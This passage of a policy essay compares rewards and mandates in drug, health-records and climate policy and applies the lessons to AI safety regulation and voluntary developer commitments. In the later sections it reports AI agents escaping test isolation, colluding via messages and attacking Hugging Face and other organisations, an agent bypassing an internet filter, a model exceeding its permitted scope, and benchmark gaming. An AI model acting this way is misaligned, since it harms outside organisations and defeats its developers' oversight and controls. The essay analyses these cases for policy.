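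The pattern has continued with cancer drugs. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, compared four drugs' trial costs with the revenue from their extra exclusivity. The manufacturers invested $156 million and stood to gain $1.24 billion, or about $7.90 of revenue for each dollar invested. Sixty percent of that revenue is a projection for one drug, ruxolitinib, because the researchers did not expect generic versions until December 2028. The extra cost to payers is somewhat lower than the revenue, since they would otherwise have paid for generics.

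Only one of the four drugs won approval for use in children, but the other trials may still have been useful, because it helps to know that a drug fails in children. Of the 59 drugs in the earlier period, 12 turned out not to work in children, and nine gained new safety information. The evidence that some antidepressants increase suicidal thinking in young people came mostly from trials that companies had run to earn this reward. Companies earned it even when the results were bad, because the FDA grants exclusivity for completing the study. An AI scheme could keep this advantage by paying developers for running a safety test and publishing the outcome, rather than for passing it.

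The 2018 analysis also suggested a fixed payment for each study. This should work well for drugs, because a trial in children costs the maker of a bestselling drug about as much as it costs any other company and does not interrupt sales to adults. A fixed payment for delaying an AI model would run into the problem in the three-firm example, where the leader gave up far more by slowing down than the others did. A reward that rises with sales suits that case better, but AI companies have no legal monopoly over their models that the government could extend by six months.

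### Requiring the trials

The Pediatric Research Equity Act lets the FDA require companies to study many new drugs, and new uses or forms of older ones, in children. It offers no reward. The agency usually lets a company start selling a drug for adults first and sets a later deadline for the children's studies.

Companies often miss these deadlines. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) covers every novel drug that the agency approved with such a requirement from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 122 (55 percent), 54 of them by the original deadline. The agency had extended or replaced 126 of the 222, which moved the deadline back by an average of 2.9 years. Ten years after approval, companies should have finished 92 percent of the studies but had finished about 60 percent.

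Some delay is understandable because sick children are hard to recruit for trials. Public records don't include the reasons a study is late. Companies completed 71 percent of the required studies of how a child's body processes a drug, but only 47 percent of those of whether the drug works, which are usually larger and harder.

The agency also had few ways to pressure a company whose study was late. It could publish a letter of noncompliance, and in theory it could ask a court to seize the drug or stop its sale, but it could not impose a fine. Seizing a drug because its study in children was late would punish the adults who depend on it. The agency therefore lacked the middle levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

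*Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) reports that 65 of 137 required studies for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019 were delayed. The FDA sent letters about nine of them. Companies later completed two of those nine, and the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter. These were probably the most difficult cases, since the agency can send a letter only after a company misses its final deadline, but a letter was usually not enough to get the study completed.

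Congress strengthened the FDA's enforcement powers on February 3, 2026. Karst explains that the agency can now pursue financial and even criminal penalties when a company has shown "a lack of due diligence", though it must first send a letter and give the company 45 days to respond. Required studies take years, so it is too early to know whether companies now complete them faster. If completion rates rise both for drugs approved under the old rules and for those approved under the new ones, this will be some of the best available evidence on how much fines improve compliance with a requirement.

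The new penalty is also limited, because the agency cannot use it against a company that has stopped selling the drug. Karst, who advises on drug law, suggests that a company could also avoid it by obtaining approval for an identical generic version of its own drug, which the Act does not cover, and withdrawing the original. He knows of no company that has done this, and the generic would need new data. But he points out that a required study can cost more than a drug with modest sales earns. When a mandate makes a product unprofitable, firms will look for a way to avoid it, and sometimes patients lose the drug as a result.

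### Which did more for children?

By simple counts, the requirement has led to more label changes and more completed studies than the reward. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*, a review of medicines for children, reports that 768 products gained new information on their labels between 2002 and 2019. The requirement alone accounted for 63 percent, the reward alone for 21 percent, and both together for 16 percent. The split was similar for the 273 studies that companies completed between September 2007 and June 2010, according to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*. The requirement alone accounted for 151, the reward alone for 51, and both together for 71.

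These counts partly reflect the design of the two laws. The requirement applies automatically to a large class of products, while the reward depends on a negotiated request. The reward is also partly meant to cover studies that the requirement cannot. According to FDA slides comparing the programmes, the agency can require studies only for the uses a company has sought for adults, and rare-disease drugs are mostly exempt, but it can request studies of other uses and of rare diseases and offer exclusivity in return.

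It is also unclear whether the reward gets studies done sooner than the requirement. A company that never finishes earns nothing, which gives it more reason to finish than a duty with no fine. But its six extra months begin only when its existing exclusivity runs out, so it has little reason to hurry. All four cancer drugs in the 2024 analysis earned the reward more than 11 years after their original approval. The required studies were planned to take 5.6 years on average, and many of those that ran late still finished in less than 11 years.

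The Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe* records that Congress wondered in 2007 why it should reward companies for studies that the FDA could require. The question is fair, because 71 studies fell under both programmes and some companies apparently earned exclusivity partly through work they already had to do. A sensible answer would be to reward only studies that go beyond what the law requires. Companies seem to expect the government to want roughly this, since one reason for declining a request was that it included studies the law did not require.

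The European Union combines rewards and requirements more tightly. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use*, a company must agree a plan for studying its drug in children, and it gets a six-month extension of patent protection if it carries out the plan. Companies were slow there too. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that they had completed 38 percent of the required studies after a median of seven years. Studies scheduled to finish after the drug went on sale to adults were 89 percent less likely to be complete than those scheduled to finish before. The timing of the duty appears to matter a great deal, presumably because a company has less reason to hurry once it has permission to sell.

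### Electronic health records

American hospitals were slow to replace paper records. A 2009 survey found that about 9 percent had at least a basic electronic system. Hospitals pay for these systems themselves, but some of the savings from avoiding repeated tests and errors go to patients, insurers and other hospitals.

The HITECH Act of 2009 used a reward first and a penalty later. From 2011, hospitals could collect payments through Medicare and through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, if they used a certified electronic health record system in specified ways. From the 2015 fiscal year, Medicare would withhold part of the annual payment increase from hospitals that had not complied, starting with a quarter of the increase and reaching three-quarters by 2017. A hospital that received $100 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care and was due a 2.4 percent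 increase would lose $600,000 in 2015 and $1.8 million in 2017.

The order matches Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's rule of thumb, since few hospitals had electronic records in 2009. The American Hospital Association (2017) puts payments under the whole incentive programme at $27 billion, and Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* gives $21 billion for acute care hospitals.

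Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha studied the results in 2017, using the association's yearly surveys from 2008 to 2015. They compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the payments with 851 that were not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), annual gains in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up by as much as the ineligible ones did, the law added

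$$(14.2-3.2)-(3.3-0.1)=7.8$$

percentage points a year. This is about 55 percent of the growth among eligible hospitals, and the rest would have happened anyway.

Over five years, 7.8 points a year amounts to about 1,660 extra hospitals with electronic records. The $21 billion works out to about $12.6 million for each extra hospital, compared with under $5 million for each eligible hospital. The $12.6 million figure is rough because the payments and the survey did not cover exactly the same period, and many hospitals would have adopted a system a few years later anyway.

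The comparison may overstate the law's effect. Psychiatric hospitals have different needs, and eligible hospitals were already adopting records faster before the payments began, so the gap between the two groups might have grown without the law. Spillovers could instead make the estimate too low. If a rehabilitation hospital bought a system to exchange records with a subsidised neighbour, the law increased adoption in the comparison group too. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of this size.

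A bigger problem is that the study cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties, so it cannot show whether rewards alone are sufficient. Congress announced both in 2009, and they mostly applied to the same hospitals. Adoption sped up several years before the first penalty took effect, which suggests that the money mattered. However, a hospital can take years to choose and install a records system, so a manager in 2012 would have considered the coming cuts as well as the payments. Adler-Milstein concluded that "incentives work", which is true of the payments and penalties combined. Children's hospitals could provide a better test of the payments alone, because they could receive Medicaid money without facing the Medicare cuts, but they are few and unusual.

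Certification was also open to abuse. In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle claims that it had obtained its certificate dishonestly. According to the Justice Department, the software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a standard list, but the company had typed in only the few codes it knew the test would use. AI developers can similarly train a model on the questions in a known benchmark. The government could respond strongly because hospitals had used the certificate to claim federal money, and lying to obtain federal money is punishable under a law from the Civil War. Rewards can therefore create penalties for dishonesty even where no safety mandate exists.

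### Subsidies and taxes in climate policy

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (*Science*, 2024), Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues examined about 1,500 climate policies from 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. The policies included subsidies, taxes, emissions trading, efficiency standards and bans.

Stechemesser and colleagues started with emissions, whereas most evaluations start with a policy and look for its effect. They looked separately at buildings, electricity, industry and transport in each country, and used a statistical search to find years when emissions fell sharply below the path expected from the country's economy, population and weather and from trends in other countries. They then checked which policies the country had introduced or tightened around that time. For example, if emissions from a country's power stations suddenly fell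 15 percent below their expected path in 2013, and the country had introduced a carbon tax and a wind power subsidy that year, the researchers would credit the fall to the combination.

Researchers who studied 1,500 climate policies found 63 large falls in emissions that they could link to policies, with a combined reduction of between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is a small number of successes for so many policies. Subsidies, bans and standards generally did better as part of a mixture than alone. Taxes were the main exception, since they could bring about large falls by themselves. Koch, one of the researchers, concluded that neither subsidies nor regulations are enough without a price on emissions, such as a carbon or energy tax.

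This is a problem for both sides of the argument about AI, because it suggests that rewards work poorly alone and that a rule can achieve less than expected if the harmful activity remains cheap. British coal power declined quickly once a carbon price made it expensive, while the government also subsidised renewable energy and planned to close the remaining plants. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a carbon price would be a charge on risk, or full liability for harm, and both are harder to apply than a tax on a measured tonne of gas.

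The method can also understate the effect of subsidies, because it detects sudden falls and a subsidy may work gradually as people replace their boilers and cars. German payments for solar power helped to make panels cheaper worldwide, including in the comparison countries, so a study of this kind would miss much of their benefit. Subsidised AI safety research could have a similarly slow and widely shared effect. The researchers also could not reliably separate the effects of combined policies, for the same reason that nobody can separate the effects of HITECH's payments from those of its cuts.

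### How long do rewards last?

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was the largest American attempt to fight climate change with rewards. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, factories, electric cars and home improvements, many of them until at least 2032. Most of the credits had no limit on their total cost, which depended on how many people claimed them.

Congress's official estimators first expected the energy credits to cost about $270 billion over ten years. In February 2024 the Congressional Budget Office raised its projected cost of the energy tax provisions by $428 billion for the decade to 2033. The two estimates cover different periods, which explains some of the rise. Private forecasts were higher, including a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate of $1.2 trillion.

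Part of the official increase came from tougher proposed limits on vehicle emissions. These would have led carmakers to sell more electric cars, and each eligible sale would have earned a credit. A mandate can therefore make a reward more expensive, because the government pays for something the law already requires. A tax credit for AI safety tests would have the same problem if Congress later made the tests compulsory without narrowing the credit.

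The rising cost of the credits made them an attractive target for cuts. President Trump signed the 2025 budget law on July 4, less than three years after the original Act. It ended the credit of up to $7,500 for a new electric car on September 30, 2025, seven years early. Credits for home solar panels expired at the end of that year. To qualify for credits, new wind and solar farms had to be under construction by July 2026 or operating by the end of 2027. Some technologies, including nuclear power and batteries, kept their support for longer. The cuts would save around $500 billion over ten years, according to official estimates.

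Supporters of the credits had hoped that recipients would defend them, since much of the new investment had gone to Republican districts. Twenty-one House Republicans signed a letter in March 2025 asking their leaders to preserve the credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the law that cut the credits back.

But regulations can disappear just as fast. The same budget law cut the fine for breaking federal fuel-economy standards to zero, though carmakers are still legally required to meet them. Biden's requirement that AI developers share their safety tests lasted less than 15 months, whereas the electric car credit in its 2022 form lasted about three years. Executive orders are especially easy to undo because the next president can cancel them with a signature.

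How long a policy lasts probably depends more on its legal form than on whether it is a reward or a mandate. The Senate can end a tax credit with a simple majority under its special procedure for budget bills, while repealing a regulatory statute usually takes 60 votes out of 100. This protection is incomplete because a fine is also revenue, so Congress can change it through the budget, as it did with the fuel-economy fines. Rewards that stay out of the budget can last a long time. Drug companies have been earning extra exclusivity for trials in children since 1997, despite constant complaints about windfalls, and Congress made both that programme and the requirement to run such trials permanent in 2012.

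Temporary rewards are a reasonable way to create knowledge and equipment, which can remain useful after the reward is repealed. A solar farm keeps producing electricity after the credit for building it has gone, and a published method for detecting deception in AI models would remain useful after a research credit ended. Temporary rewards are a poor way to secure precautions that have to continue for every new model, because a developer can stop running a safety test as soon as nobody pays for it or requires it.

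### Measurement, standards and time

A regulator could measure the result in each of these industries. A drug company either submits a study or doesn't, and instruments and fuel records give a good estimate of a power station's emissions. Even a hospital's use of its software leaves records that an auditor can inspect. AI regulators can also count tests and reports, but they have no unit for the risk that remains after a developer runs the tests.

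They also lack a settled body of methods. The FDA's written requests specify the disease, the number of studies and children, and the trial design, which the agency can do because researchers have run clinical trials for decades. An AI regulator could copy this procedure by writing a separate list of tests for each major model, then rewarding or requiring their completion. But it would need staff who understood the newest models about as well as the developers do. It would also have to work faster than the FDA, which took an average of 261 days after a company's first proposal to issue a written request. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

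Speed matters even more when something goes wrong. Doctors can change a dose after a late study, and a hospital can replace bad software. Climate damage is harder to reverse, but it builds up over decades, so governments have many chances to correct a weak policy. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and they may replace a model they still control before a study of it is due. The European drug studies suggest that companies do much more of the required work when it is due before a product goes on sale. Setting the deadline before release would matter even more for AI tests, since an extension of 2.9 years, the average for children's drug trials, could easily outlast the model.

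## How AI developers have behaved under voluntary terms

AI developers have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, and some of those promises can now be compared with what the developers did. Most carried no reward for keeping them and no set penalty for breaking them. The record is therefore good evidence of what happens without penalties but weaker evidence about well-funded incentives, because a developer that skipped a promised test when nobody paid for it might have run it for $20 million.

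### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple followed a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models, protect model weights from theft, share information about dangers and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

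The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed its rivals could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers any model more powerful than the company's own best, and says the companies intend to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order but left these commitments in place.

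In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answered each one for every company. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

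The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
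| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Bounties for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest of these figures overstates what the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and so fulfilled the promise to mark such content without doing anything. The lowest is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives Palantir no credit for weight security, while its results table gives it full marks.

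Companies did best on the promises that suited their business. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every danger on the White House's list, and only those two had agreed to give the government access to more than public information.

The score counts only what companies documented publicly, so a company that did everything it promised and documented half of it would score the same as one that did half and documented it all. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a score of 53 percent doesn't mean that companies broke half of their promises. Secrecy is most reasonable for security, where a full description of the defences could help a thief. Still, for each security question, at least one company's public documents were enough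 to satisfy it, so other companies could probably disclose more.

Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the promises were vague. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The same eight commitments also applied to every company, including some that mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

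Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledge, and this is the study's most important gap for a comparison with incentives. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent, and the September group averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge changed little, and a government that had paid for compliance would have sent most of its money to companies that were already complying.

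### OpenAI's 20 percent

A voluntary commitment should be easier to check if it includes a number. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would dedicate, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team to lead the work. Both team leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Arbel's figure of 1 or 2 percent refers to this team.

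OpenAI explained that it would spread the team's work across its research groups. In a letter to US senators that summer, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that this had always covered safety work across the whole company. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because in it OpenAI dedicated the computing power to a problem and described the new team as its main bet for solving it. Many readers, apparently including people on the team, had understood the computing power to be the team's budget.

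Kwon's version also changed the base of the percentage, from the computing power OpenAI had secured in 2023 to its current resources. Suppose a company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units three years later. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 20 units, or 2 percent of the later total, while a fifth of current resources is 200 units. Under Kwon's wording, a fast-growing company promises far more computing power but can count a much wider range of work as safety. Without a published breakdown of OpenAI's computing, outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept either version. Growth is unlikely to explain the shortfall Arbel describes, because the team lasted less than a year.

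A binding rule or a tax credit would have had to define both the base and the qualifying work. With a tax credit, the ambiguity would have come up when OpenAI claimed the money, while an auditor could still ask about it. Nobody had a right to ask about the voluntary pledge, and the dispute became public only after people had resigned.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was more demanding. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 said the company would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. This promise was easy to keep while the safety measures kept up, but would have become very hard to keep once they fell behind, because Anthropic would have had to stop while its competitors continued.

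In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also pointed out that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and made little progress on safety rules.

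The argument is reasonable up to a point. If a dangerous model arrives next month whether or not Anthropic builds one, a pause by Anthropic may achieve little and cause it to lose any influence over how the industry develops. But every developer could make the same argument about the others, and then none would pause. In terms of the participation condition, Anthropic has kept the promise for cases in which *d*, the value of the lost lead, is small. It has withdrawn the promise for cases in which *d* is large, as in a close race, which is when the public would most want a developer to be able to stop.

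Anthropic at least changed its policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it, but a company can amend its own promise whenever it likes. A legal duty would also have applied to Anthropic's rivals, and so reduced the competitive disadvantage that the company gave as its reason for the change.

### A federal review that developers may skip

In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, Trump asked developers to show their models to the government. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials first develop classified tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and help officials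 choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licence or any other compulsory approval.

The review comes before the release to partners, not just before the public launch. This is sensible because a review tied to a public launch would have missed Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. But developers are not paid for the delay. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A month's delay may do more harm to a company whose rival is about to launch than to one with a comfortable lead.

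Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that officials discussed the review framework on August 4 with a group that included those three companies as well as Meta and Nvidia. Attending a meeting doesn't show that a company has submitted a model, and the White House had no plan to publish the details, so participation is difficult to check from outside.

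The secrecy also led to a complaint about fairness. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Knowing the rules early and having a say over which partners get a model first could benefit a developer. If only large companies receive these benefits, the order slightly rewards them for their size.

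There is a decent case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because developers could prepare their models for a published test, as eClinicalWorks did with its health-records software. But that risk doesn't justify hiding the testing procedure or the names of the models tested.

In 2023, leading developers pledged to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models. According to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had also given the institute access beforehand. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, but the published description didn't cover what would happen if a company disregarded the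 results.

Liu notes that as soon as Trump signed the order, people working on AI policy called on Congress to make the review compulsory. A compulsory review would settle who takes part. But the 30-day window would still open only when a developer was ready to share its model, and the most serious incidents of the summer happened before that stage.

### What voluntary controls missed

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

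The victim went public four days before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's controls had failed to keep the agents apart or raise the alarm in time.

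Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as far back as April. In early August, Nolan reported that Meta had become the third major laboratory to disclose a breach of another company's systems during safety testing.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that developers discovered virtually all such cases after the fact, and concludes that the early-warning systems built since 2023 have clearly failed. They did fail in these cases, but an attack that a developer stops in time is much less likely to reach the news, so the known incidents can't show how often the controls work. Reliable figures would require developers to record their near misses and let someone outside the company see the records.

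The known cases also don't show that a mandate would have done better. These breaches happened during tests, which the 2023 commitments asked companies to run. A law that only required more tests of hacking ability might have caused more incidents. A useful rule would have needed to cover how developers isolate their agents, how quickly they must notice an escape, and whom they must tell. Enforcing it would also have required inspectors who could find flaws in a test's configuration before the agents did.

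### Pauses that no law required

The companies' response is better evidence for voluntary restraint. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work, that OpenAI was using to prepare models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

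On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed its Muse model for safety and security reasons.

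No federal rule required any of these pauses, and nobody paid the companies for them. This suggests that developers will sometimes give up an advantage without being legally required to. GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example, because OpenAI's own tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within its permitted scope, and the company held it back before release.

The August pauses are less impressive, since they followed attacks on other organisations. They were also short, and each company decided what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A two-week pause may have been long enough to fix the faults OpenAI had found, but if it wasn't, outsiders could not have required a longer one.

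It is also unclear how voluntary the pauses were. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and politicians were proposing new rules during an election campaign. Companies often restrain themselves when they expect a law, as the economic models of voluntary action predict. Concern for safety, fear of lawsuits, customers' anger and the prospect of regulation would all have pushed OpenAI in the same direction, so its behaviour doesn't reveal how much each one mattered.

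Anthropic weakened its general promise to pause in February, then stopped some of its riskier work in August. OpenAI had made no such promise in its 2023 commitments but paused more than Anthropic did. These developers' written promises have been poor predictors of their behavior. The size and publicity of the latest accident may have influenced them more, which is worrying if the first very serious accident cannot be reversed.

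### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company is called xAI in some accounts and SpaceX in others. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, are not on the list.

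The National Law Review describes the document's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, with attention to hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then test the whole arrangement, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure management acts on them.

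Banks and other large companies already use much the same structure to manage risk. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on today's technical methods. A rule that prescribes a particular safety test may be out of date in a year, but a company will still need someone independent to check its work.

The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test, or what a board must do about a serious finding. The company can choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private. No federal agency supervises compliance, and the accord sets no penalties. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

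The pact's wording is weaker than the four layers suggest. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin used to negotiate agreements for the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, and the law requires the terms of those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has violated such a statement.

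Speed and flexibility are the main points in the accord's favour. The president and six executives agreed on this one-page text in an afternoon, while a statute might have taken Congress years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks companies will be able to adapt their controls as the technology changes, and that audits may reveal flaws before anyone is hurt. If something goes wrong, the audit records could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, similarly argues that existing law already punishes negligence, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Critics reply that the law punishes negligence only after the damage has been done.

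Cato also argues that the accord is partly enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks a public promise. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, and has often done so when companies misdescribed how they protect customers' data. So a developer that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one would risk legal action.

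A case based on the accord alone would be much harder to bring. A company that says it believes it should hire an auditor, and then doesn't hire one, has not obviously deceived anyone. The commission would need a more definite statement, such as a claim on the company's website that an auditor had approved its controls. Even then, a first case of deception usually ends in an order to stop, not a large fine. This kind of enforcement also gives companies a reason to make vague promises or none.

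Cato recognises part of this problem. A new frontier laboratory that never signed could ignore the accord unless courts came to treat it as the standard of care, which would take time. Cato also worries about the opposite danger, that officials will punish companies too freely because nobody has defined "robust" controls or which sanctions the government may use. It cites the use of export controls against Anthropic's models as a possible precedent. A statute would at least set out what a developer had to do and what would happen if it didn't.

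Part of the accord also repeats earlier commitments, as Eastland notes that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already agreed to independent evaluators. Amodei had called in mid-September for the industry to slow down until safeguards caught up, and for outside evaluators to work permanently inside the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the evaluators and agreed about the pace. Sanger credits the accord with embedding experts who could raise the alarm, which would go beyond the 2023 commitments. But the accord contains nothing about slowing down, as the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out.

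Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough and so followed them with an executive order. The 2026 accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it sets no date and names no event that would lead to legislation.

### Since the signing

The first results were administrative steps by the White House's AI task force, which held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle advanced AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models.

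The companies' December 3 meeting with officials produced deadlines. CNA reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will monitor its models, including for unexpected access to outside systems. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by then too.

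These terms are more definite than the accord, and they address the kind of failure that led to the summer's breaches. They also show how slowly a voluntary scheme can move after a quick signing. The auditors are due three months after the ceremony and the minimum standards a month later, although OpenAI had needed only weeks in the summer to stop and restart its largest training run.

Reporters will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to learn what the auditor was allowed to see. If a company falsely claimed to have hired one, the Federal Trade Commission would have a much stronger case than the accord gives it. Representative Ro Khanna wants auditors to report to a federal agency, which would let the government learn of a serious finding even if the company wanted to keep it quiet.

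## What binding AI rules have done so far

The largest American developers already have some safety duties under state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. There is even less evidence on binding rules than on voluntary promises, because it comes mostly from eleven months of California's law and the first stages of a European law.

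### What the three states require

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that every developer of such a model must publish a report on it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident". The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

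Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must review it at least once a year. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models inside the company.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach, but employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. According to National Law Review, the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model must report incidents but risks little if it doesn't.

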